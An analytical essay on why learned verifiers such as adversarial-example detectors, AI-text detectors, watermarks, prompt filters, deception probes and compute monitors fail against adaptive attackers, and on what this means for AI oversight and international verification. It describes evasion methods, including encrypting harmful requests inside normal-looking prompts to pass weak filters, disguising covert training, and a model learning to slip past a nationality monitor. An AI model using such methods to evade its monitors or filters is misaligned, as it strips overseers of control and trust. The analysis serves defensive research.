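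According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the adversarial form, somebody deliberately changes the statistic without changing the property it is meant to measure. This can also happen without intent. For example, training that rewards a model for a low score on a deception probe can lower the score without making the model less deceptive.

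Research on strategic classification assumes that people will cheat if passing is worth more to them than the cost of the points they need. Suppose a verifier passes anyone who scores at least 50, passing is worth $100, and each extra point costs $10. Everyone who scores between 40 and 50 will then pay to reach 50. The designer can raise the threshold to 60, which makes cheating unprofitable for people below 50, but then honest people who score between 50 and 60 also have to pay to pass. In general, the threshold has to rise by the value of passing divided by the cost of a point. If a point costs only $1, that is a rise of 100 points.

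Easy manipulation therefore hurts honest people as well as the verifier. A student whose plain style scores close to a detector's threshold may have to rewrite good sentences. To separate cheats from honest people without this side effect, a verifier needs a score that takes cheats more effort to achieve than it takes honest people. Proof-of-learning was meant to provide this, but the easiest forgeries take a small fraction of the computation that honest training does.

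This explanation fits proof-of-learning, AI-text detectors, membership inference and the probes that reacted to disobedience instead of dishonesty. It is a weaker fit for guards that read a chatbot's answers. An answer that explains how to make a weapon has to contain the explanation in some form, and an attacker who removes it gains nothing. In this case, as in verbatim extraction of training data, the measurement is close to the property being measured, which makes it harder to fake.

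### Room for honest variation

A verifier has to accept honest cases that differ from one another, and a cheat can exploit the tolerance this requires. The proof-of-learning forgery that takes the least compute exploits only this tolerance, by keeping every step shorter than the threshold δ needed to allow for honest hardware noise. A developer who answers an accusation with a false training log exploits the same tolerance. Someone who inserts a false sentence into a watermarked answer relies on the detector's tolerance for editing.

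An adversary has more room to evade a verifier when honest cases vary more. Two honest replays of a training step differ only by rounding errors, whereas two honest essays may have hardly a phrase in common. An adversary who wants a text to pass as human can imitate any kind of human writing. The total variation bound on AI-text detectors quantifies this.

However, some attacks would work even if the verifier allowed no tolerance. The decoy attack on proof-of-learning would still succeed because the verifier replays only genuine training. Erasing a text watermark doesn't depend on tolerance for edits either, because a completely reworded text contains no mark, and even a detector that tolerated more editing would find nothing.

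### Good averages and bad worst cases

A test set measures average error, while an attacker looks for the input with the worst error. Research on adversarial examples has the longest record of what happens when designers confuse average error with worst-case error. After attackers had defeated most methods for classifying altered images correctly, researchers turned to detecting and rejecting those images, which seemed easier.

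Carlini and Wagner examined ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). One was a second classifier that separated doctored pictures of digits from normal ones with 98% accuracy when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the original classifier into a single function that had one extra class, "doctored". They then searched for small changes to the pictures that would make this function output a wrong digit. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the original classifier alone.

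Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against attacks tailored to them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. The designers had found features of the attacks they tried and assumed that all doctored pictures had those features.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers seldom think breaking a single defence is worth a paper, so they break several at once: ten in one paper from 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

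Some of the original evaluations reported results that no defence could achieve. Carlini describes a 2023 conference paper that reported attackers succeeding only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so such an attacker could replace the picture with any other.

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that even resistance to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

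Trained image decoders, AI-text detectors and guards all fit this account. An accuser who presents only the passages that a membership test flagged also exploits the gap between average and worst case, but by selecting errors instead of creating them. The account does not fit the proof-of-learning forgery that takes the least computation. That attack follows directly from the rule, so the designers could have found it on paper, without a larger test set. The account also does not fit the false-alarm rate of a text watermark, because someone without the key has no information to guide a search for an innocent text that triggers the detector.

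### Why detection was not the easier task

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why so many detectors failed. In that paper, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2.

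The classifier receives a picture x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any picture it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector correctly labels every picture it accepts within that distance, so the label is right. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

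The theorem gives a quick test of whether a claim about a detector is plausible. One detector for small colour photographs was claimed to be at least 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against changes of size 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time was only 30% accurate. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

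By contrast, the results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. The highest proven accuracy was 39% for a classifier at one distance and 37% for a detector at twice that distance.

The proof has two main limits. The search in the second step would take far too long in practice, so the theorem does not rule out a robust detector if extra computation could make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it could, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data is the greater obstacle. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B, which excludes measures such as the size of a sticker on a picture.

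The number of words replaced in a text does qualify as a measure of distance, so the result also applies to AI-text detectors that may answer "unsure". If such a detector could withstand any 20 replacements, somebody could in principle build one that withstands any 10 and always gives a verdict. Allowing "unsure" therefore at most doubles the number of replacements a detector can withstand, as long as the replacements do not change who really wrote the text. The theorem has little bearing on jailbreaks, because attackers can write any prompt and need not stay close to an innocent one.

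### Attackers who move second

Designers usually publish or release a verifier before attackers choose their method. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models. For most of these defences, the reported success rate of attacks was almost zero. Nasr and colleagues studied each defence, then chose how to attack it from several kinds of automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of them, a fixed set of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time.

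Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so these figures do not show that the attacks needed little of it. They do argue that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Each bit added to the key of a good cipher doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost nothing to the work of honest users. None of the learned verifiers in the table lets its designers increase an attacker's work so much while adding so little for honest users.

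Generative models now do some of the searching for attacks. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to attack published image defences using each defence's original code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the defences, Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%. Current models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what agents can do today. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

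Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed gradually. Rando and colleagues noted that human experts still found the worst prompts for chatbots, although automated methods easily beat people on images. This is one reason an attacker can defeat an image watermark with half a second of computing but needs hours of work to defeat a guard.

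Acting after the designer helps an attacker most when the designer cannot respond, as with watermarks in pictures that are already online. But many verifiers failed when nobody was trying to fool them, including the probes that gave false answers higher honesty scores in role-play and the membership tests whose benchmarks compared old articles with new ones.

### A theorem about equal contests

These attacks leave open whether a better defence exists that nobody has found. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, consider every program that either side could run within a limit on its size, which roughly stands for computing power. They prove that every task of learning to classify things allows at least one of the following:

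- **A watermark.** In this theorem the word means a set of secret test questions that identify a copied classifier. Anyone who uses the copy makes too many errors on them, while somebody who trained independently does well. The questions look like ordinary data.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender trains an accurate classifier and accepts ordinary questions. If an attacker sends questions that cause many errors, the defender notices and refuses.
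- **A transferable attack.** The attacker writes questions that look ordinary and on which every defender of similar computing power makes too many errors, without seeing any defender's classifier.

The proof uses a game between an owner who writes the secret questions and a copier who holds the owner's classifier. The copier wins by answering correctly or by recognising the questions as a trap. Each side can choose from only finitely many programs of the permitted size, so the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

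If the copier does well at equilibrium, a defender can use the copier's strategy to screen incoming questions. The defender refuses the questions if the strategy flags them as a trap, or if its answers often differ from those of the defender's own classifier. If the copier does badly, the owner has ordinary-looking questions that anyone who holds the classifier will answer badly. These questions are a watermark if independently trained classifiers answer them well, and a transferable attack if those classifiers also answer them badly.

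Głuch and colleagues also construct a task that has a transferable attack. Half of its data is encrypted in a way that allows calculation without decryption. The attacker learns roughly where the boundary between two classes lies, chooses points very close to it and encrypts them, so the defender can't see that they are unusually hard. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack must involve something similar to encryption, namely two sources of data that differ greatly but that no program within the limit can tell apart. If the rule to be learned comes from a simple enough family, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

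The theorem does not establish which outcome holds for recognising AI text or dangerous requests. The definitions also require the verifier to judge a batch of questions from a known source of data, which a teacher with one essay cannot do.

Another obstacle is that the theorem guarantees a watermark or a defence only against opponents with roughly the square root of one's own computing power. From this, Głuch and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that if an attacker uses T operations and a defence exists, T² operations are enough to build one. A fast graphics processor can run an attack of 10¹⁵ operations in about a second, but at the same speed 10³⁰ operations would take about 30 million years. T² is an upper bound, so a real defence may need far fewer operations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

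### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A company that filters a chatbot's prompts wants the filter to use much less computation than the chatbot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts. Any filter much faster than that model will fail to tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

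The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until the solver has done a set amount of computation. The puzzle's maker picks two secret primes with product n. The solver must square a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help.

The maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11 and r = 2, ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, but the maker can ignore multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 in the exponent. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are very large, nobody knows a practical shortcut for an ordinary computer that works without using the primes.

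In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits, so the attacker can substitute it for the random digits that a program uses to write innocent prompts. The resulting prompt reads normally. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle by performing t squarings, then decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can't perform that many squarings can't detect the request.

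No ordinary chatbot is built to do this, and Ball and colleagues call their model contrived. The theorem therefore shows that a weak prompt filter cannot guard some models, but it doesn't show that any existing model is one of them. They note that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical.

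Ball and colleagues argue that a company with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's own abilities and do without the untrusted model. They also show that even much stronger filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, though this requires a model that conspires with its users.

They prove a similar result for filters that read the answers. It holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example of harm is a message locked in a puzzle that no practical filter could solve. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if an efficient program can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Chemical-weapon instructions that a non-expert can follow are closer to this easy case than a business plan with a hidden purpose.

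The theorem about prompts also assumes that the filter can't see inside the model. A probe reads activations the model has already computed, so if the model has unlocked a harmful request, those activations might well represent it. The probe may not recognise the request, but the proof doesn't rule out that it could. The result gives a reason to prefer guards that read activations or answers to guards that read only prompts.

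### Unknown null distributions

Zhang and colleagues argued that an accuser using membership inference can't obtain the null distribution, a problem that has little to do with clever attackers. Deception probes and AI-text detectors have a milder form of this problem, because their designers set thresholds on samples that may not resemble the cases the tools are later used on.

Rando and colleagues also note that for large language models the property itself may lack a clear definition. When the web contains many near-copies of a text, it is unclear which counts as the training item. Nobody has formally defined a harmful answer either. A null distribution describes what happens when an accusation is false, so it is of little use until people agree on what would make the accusation true.

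An unknown null distribution explains false alarms but not misses, which also occur when the distribution is known. Text watermarks have the best-understood null distribution of the cases here, yet people can still erase them. In proof-of-learning, the verifier can measure honest replay noise on known hardware, but the early scheme still accepted forged logs.

### Whether learning is the cause

The simplest text watermark involves no trained classifier, yet replacing words with synonyms erases it, and the random-walk theorem suggests that a different key or scheme wouldn't help. Signed metadata is as sound as a digital signature, but taking a screenshot removes it. Learning can't be the cause of these two failures. Trained verifiers also aren't always weaker than the alternatives. When researchers reworded machine-generated text, trained classifiers often lost less of their detection rate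 than tests of how predictable the text is did.

In the erasure cases, it matters who needs the evidence. A news agency that signs its photographs wants people to find the signature, because the agency loses credit if it is missing. A student who submits a chatbot's essay wants the watermark to be missing so that the essay passes. A signature scheme stops people from forging evidence, but it can't stop them from removing it.

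Learning matters much more for forgery. A forger who wants to put a false C2PA statement on a photograph has to obtain a signing key, deceive an issuer or break the cryptography. Fooling a trained decoder into reporting a watermark takes only a small change to the pixels, and the record of adversarial examples suggests that such a change usually exists. Forgers also beat proof-of-learning, which has no trained classifier but uses a threshold based on measurements of ordinary training. In both cases the designers had no proof that a forgery would be hard to find.

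Such proofs rest on assumptions that may be false. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are in the mathematics underlying some deployed algorithms, so they already existed when people trusted those algorithms. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model in July. One seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

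Cryptographic failures are often easier to establish than those of learned verifiers. Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code to check whether it recovers keys and signs messages. A small speed-up, like the one for AES, is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Green welcomes the timing because attacks found while the new standards are being chosen can show which problems are really hard.

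Green's hope depends on some of those problems remaining hard to solve. Cryptographers can replace a broken assumption only if they have another that holds, and the December statement says that the new standards rely on different mathematics. A replacement also does little for old evidence, because anyone who can forge signatures under the broken scheme can backdate them. An agency's archive would therefore need independent timestamps or new signatures. Still, cryptography gives a verifier a short list of assumptions that outsiders can attack directly. A trained classifier's assumptions are spread over millions of numbers, and an attacker may be the first to learn which of them is false.

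### What the better repairs share

The strongest repairs change the order of events or the source of the evidence, and most of them leave the classifier out altogether. Four methods recur:

- **Commitment.** The prover fixes the evidence before learning what the verifier will check. A camera that signs a picture when it takes it does this for a photograph, much as a hash of the checkpoints does for a training log.
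- **Random audits.** The verifier chooses which parts to check only after the commitment.
- **Planted randomness.** The verifier makes a random choice before the adversary acts and later looks for its trace. Canaries and text watermarks both use this method.
- **Recomputation.** The verifier repeats part of the work itself, so a cheat has to match an actual result instead of imitating its usual appearance.

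Each method removes one of the attacker's advantages. Requiring attackers to commit before a random audit prevents them from moving last. Planted randomness provides a null distribution based on the verifier's own random choices, so nobody has to know how models or people usually behave. Exact recomputation removes the tolerance that attackers could exploit.

The methods depend on one another. A commitment does little to stop a forger who can predict the audit, as the decoy attack showed, and even a random audit is of little use if each check allows a wide tolerance.

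They also need something from the person under suspicion. A company that wants payment for training a model can be made to commit to a log, because it won't get the money without one. A university can ask students to keep drafts, but this is a weak commitment because a patient cheat can type out a chatbot's essay over several evenings. When the author of a fake photograph is anonymous, there is no one to ask for a record of how it was made.

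These methods suit deception probes least. A verifier has no earlier record of the model's beliefs to audit and no calculation it could repeat to check whether an answer was sincere. Guards also lack a record of users' intentions, so their operators depend on controlling access and retraining.

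## When oversight can rely on a learned detector

When a verifier has no record to audit and no calculation to repeat, a learned detector may provide the only evidence. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on how overseers use it. They use detectors in four ways, with very different demands.

| Use | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a closer look | Choosing which transcripts an investigator reads | Few enough flags to check, and somebody who can establish the truth |
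| Deterring | Warning companies that inspectors monitor their chips | A detection rate that holds up under attack, and a penalty that outweighs the gain |
| Deciding a case alone | Failing a student because of a score | Almost no false alarms among people like the accused, and resistance to forgery |
| Serving as a training target | Rewarding a model for a low deception score | Accuracy that survives a long search for answers that fool the detector |

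Training is the most demanding use of a detector, because it works like an adaptive attack with a very large budget. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* concludes that a monitor that isn't robust to the pressure of training can still help evaluate models, but can't oversee their training. Repeated evaluation also creates some pressure toward models that evade the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive models and a developer tests 20 deceptive versions of one model. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and the developer may then release it. A second detector not used in the selection would give a fairer final check.

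### When bad cases are rare

Suppose a company screens a million transcripts of AI agents at work, and 100 of them contain sabotage. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 9,999 innocent transcripts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The detector is still useful for choosing what to read. A random sample of 10,089 transcripts would contain about one case of sabotage, while the same number of flagged transcripts contains 90. But at ten minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts would take about 1,700 hours, most of one investigator's working year.

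If an adaptive attack cuts the detection rate to 10%, the detector catches only 10 cases and raises as many false alarms as before, so about one flag in 1,000 is right. The company might not notice, because the total number of flags falls only from 10,089 to 10,009, and the number of false alarms normally varies by more than that. The company could plant known examples of sabotage among the transcripts and count how many the detector flags, but this would reveal the problem only if the examples resembled the new attack.

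A detector that decides cases alone must raise far fewer false alarms. For 95% of its flags to be right at a 90% detection rate, it could raise at most four false alarms in the whole million, or about one per 250,000 innocent transcripts. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about 750,000 innocent transcripts without a false alarm. An operator can accept a much higher rate where a mistake does little harm, as when a chatbot refuses a harmless request.

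Detectors for monitoring AI agreements have the same base-rate problem. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect whether a graphics processor is training a model, using only readings such as power, temperature and memory use. A regulator could use it to look for secret training runs without seeing anybody's data. It caught 98.9% of training at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and 97% of its flags were right, but more than half of the test data came from training. If only one job in 1,000 were forbidden training, about 3% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

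Even a weak flag from a detector can justify a mild response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should start by asking for clarification. If doubts remain, the verifier could investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and later require a temporary halt to computing or impose a partial penalty.

### What a cheat stands to lose

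A detector can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud assume that a dishonest developer will lie about training data only if the lie will probably go undetected. They call such a developer a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography.

Suppose that cheating gains a company 50 and that detection brings a penalty of 100. At a 90% detection rate the average penalty is 90, so the company loses 40 by cheating. At a 10% detection rate the average penalty is only 10, so the company gains 40, minus the cost of the attack that lowered the rate. Cheating therefore pays whenever the attack costs less than 40. In general, with gain G, penalty L, detection rate p and attack cost c, cheating pays if

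G − pL − c > 0.

The expense of an attack can therefore deter cheating even when the attack would work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured how much training slows when it is disguised as ordinary use of a model. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one graphics processor, where the operator's software could not falsify its readings, and tried four disguises. These slowed training by 28–69%, so the same training took about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the undisguised run cost 20 in the example above, a disguise would add between 8 and 45. At a 10% detection rate, the cheapest disguise would leave a profit of 32, while the most expensive would turn cheating into a small loss. The disguise that was hardest to detect also limited training to a small fraction of the model's parameters, which would probably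 reduce the gain from cheating.

Deterrence fails when the gain from cheating is large compared with any credible penalty. If the gain were 95 instead of 50, a cheat would still come out ahead at a 90% detection rate, even without using an available free attack. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI may weigh the gain and the penalty this way. Detection also has to come early enough to stop the cheat from using the forbidden model. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay written with James McKeon, describes a similar aim in nuclear inspections, which are meant to detect diverted material in time.

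False alarms weaken deterrence if the verifier punishes every flag. With monthly inspections and a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest company would have an 11% chance of at least one undeserved penalty a year. The verifier therefore needs a way to confirm a flag before imposing a penalty.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

These calculations need a detection rate measured against people trying to evade the detector. When Nasr and colleagues tested language-model defences, human contestants succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of older attacks always failed. A test should therefore include skilled people as well as automated searches. Nasr and colleagues also checked by hand that the attacks had beaten the defence rather than exploited a flaw in the scoring.

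The testers should state what the attackers knew, how long they worked and how much they spent. The test budget should reflect what a successful attack would be worth. In the deterrence example, a cheat would pay up to 40 for an attack that cuts detection to 10%, so a test team that gave up after spending 5 would have shown little about whether the detector is secure.

Rahman and Tajdari's study shows why the attacks must also be new to the detector. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector on them. In the last round, the attackers could study the detector's internal workings. The table gives the range of detection rates across the disguises in each round. For the last column, the researchers retrained the detector on every disguise except the one they were testing.

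| Round | Before retraining | Retrained on the same disguise | Retrained only on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one processor | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several processors | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, detector's workings known | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Retraining always defeated the known disguises, but this is almost no evidence of how the detector would handle a new one. The last column is better evidence, although the same team designed both the disguises and the detector. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, especially where training uses many processors at once. Their results support this for the disguises they tried on groups of up to eight processors, but are much less reassuring about an attacker who has a copy of the detector.

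Gargiulo and Kulp also found that a new disguise reduced detection more than a new model did. For the hardest disguise, their detector caught 86–100% of training when it had seen the disguise before but not the model, and 48–88% when it had seen the model but not the disguise. An extra rule raised the lower range to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule to catch this disguise, so the higher figure doesn't measure performance against an unfamiliar one.

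Before measuring detection, testers should fix the false-alarm rate at a level acceptable for the intended use. They need fresh innocent cases that resemble those the detector will be used on and that its designers have not seen. They also need many attacks, because even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 1%.

A test result also goes out of date. The overseer should repeat the test whenever the detector or the monitored model changes or somebody publishes a relevant attack. Regular tests in between are also necessary because an adversary who finds a new attack will keep it secret.

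### Combining detectors

A second detector helps if it catches cases that the first one misses. In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 cases of sabotage, the company might have two detectors, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In the table, their errors are independent except in the last column, where one attack makes both detectors miss the same 90 cases.

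| Rule | False alarms | Caught without an attack | Caught if an attack beats one detector | Caught if an attack beats both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 9,999 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Flag if either objects | 19,898 | 99 | 91 | 10 |
| Flag only if both object | 100 | 81 | 9 | 10 |

If the company investigates a transcript whenever either of its two detectors flags it, an attacker has to evade both, but investigators have twice as many false alarms to check. Investigating only transcripts that both detectors flag removes nearly all the false alarms, but an attacker then has to evade only one. Neither rule helps against a weakness that the detectors share.

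Detectors often share weaknesses. Text steered past one AI-text detector often evaded others, and a language model that monitors copies of itself may excuse their misconduct. According to *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), monitors become more alike as they improve, so developers should measure the benefit of combining them on the monitors they plan to use. Combining different kinds of evidence may work better, but the gains so far are modest. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim gave a monitor access to a deception probe's readings and found improvements they call "weak but encouraging".

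Extra detectors also do little good if they all guard the same route. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI computing into four tasks:

- checking that declared work happened as described
- checking that this work followed the rules
- checking that known data centres did no undeclared work
- checking that there are no hidden data centres

A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks. If the detection rates are 95%, 90%, 90% and 20%, in that order, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre, which has an 80% chance of escaping detection. Adding another detector at the known data centres would not reduce that chance.

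### Recomputation, hardware and inspection

Several proposals for verifying agreements between states give learned detectors a minor role. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to catch a state hiding a large training run. They expect that what a state's chips are doing will be hard to classify from measurements such as power use. Their proposals rely more on tracking chips from the factory, sending inspectors to count them, and repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

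They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still exchange enough data with the outside to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a large model efficiently with other groups. This makes a forbidden activity impractical, so the verifier depends less on recognising it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and verify compliance partly by tracking chips.

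Hardware measurements can give a worst-case limit that classifiers lack, but the limit may be loose. A power meter measures energy, but the operator controls how much energy each calculation takes. Suppose an honest operator could use anywhere from 80 to 120 units of energy on 100 declared operations. A cheating operator can do them with 80 units and use the other 40 for hidden work. If each hidden operation takes half a unit, that is enough for 80 of them, provided the machine has time.

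*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies this reasoning to measurements of NVIDIA's A100 processor. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A cheating schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

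Repeating the declared work narrows the range of energy it could honestly have used. With this and other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059, which is still about three weeks of the machine's full capacity per year. The calculation also assumes the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

Full recomputation would be stronger but is impractical. Choi and colleagues point out that a government would need as much computing power as all the developers combined to repeat every training run. Verifiers therefore have to sample, and much of the other equipment they would need is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says proof-of-training methods still need research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data traffic of AI clusters, but it does not address undeclared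 clusters.

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, so inspection of this kind could start sooner than monitoring with chip features, network taps and power sensors. They think states could probably circumvent those technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. But interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal or skilled at lying those people are.

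Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that an agreement to slow AI doesn't need new technology. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI systems could search this material for possible violations, which people would then investigate. A detector can work in this role despite many false alarms, because a flag only leads to an investigation, but inspectors might never look at the violations it misses.

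One objection is that companies would have to reveal their secrets to a rival state. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of those secrets. This suggests the extra loss would be small, but it may not persuade the companies. Panda writes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group from several countries including China, treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches and stress that they differ in maturity.

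Existing commitments are much weaker than any of these proposals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

### Evidence about a model's intentions

The main argument for using imperfect deception detectors is that verifiers could repeat an entire training run exactly and still not know whether the resulting model is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, believe a detector with any signal at all could reduce the risks from deceptive models. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* considers two alternatives. Developers could test a model in every high-risk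 situation it might meet, or restrict it so tightly that it could do no great harm whatever its intentions. FAR.AI's team thinks neither can yet give high confidence, but also warns against releasing an untrusted model with a lie detector as the only protection.

Researchers still lack confirmed examples of strategic deception, in which a model acts to give someone a false belief, so nobody can yet measure how well a detector catches it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that such examples are hard to confirm because a misleading act may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens the door.

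The same doubt arises with AI models. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Training also rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could have been a plan to mislead the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it was more likely a learned habit. They suggest changing what a model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Such experiments can provide evidence for or against an explanation, but each example takes careful work.

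This uncertainty affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and they run a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows what probability they should assign after running it.

| Detection rate | Suspicion after an alarm | Suspicion after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
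| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |

An alarm is a good reason to investigate even if the detector misses most deceptive models, as long as false alarms are rare. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the detection rate is high, and nobody knows that rate for strategic deception. A developer can therefore use today's detectors to find problems, but should give a clean result little weight in a safety case.

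*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of ways a safety case can fail. One is circularity, where part of the argument relies on its conclusion. A developer would make this mistake by citing a model's good behaviour in tests as proof of honesty while assuming that the model was not faking that behaviour. The checklist also covers whether developers have looked for evidence against their own claim.

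Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous AI development only with an approved safety case. They use limits on training computation as a substitute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough. These limits are easier to check, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not capture the harmful abilities that governments want to prevent. As algorithms improve, developers can also train more capable models within a fixed limit.
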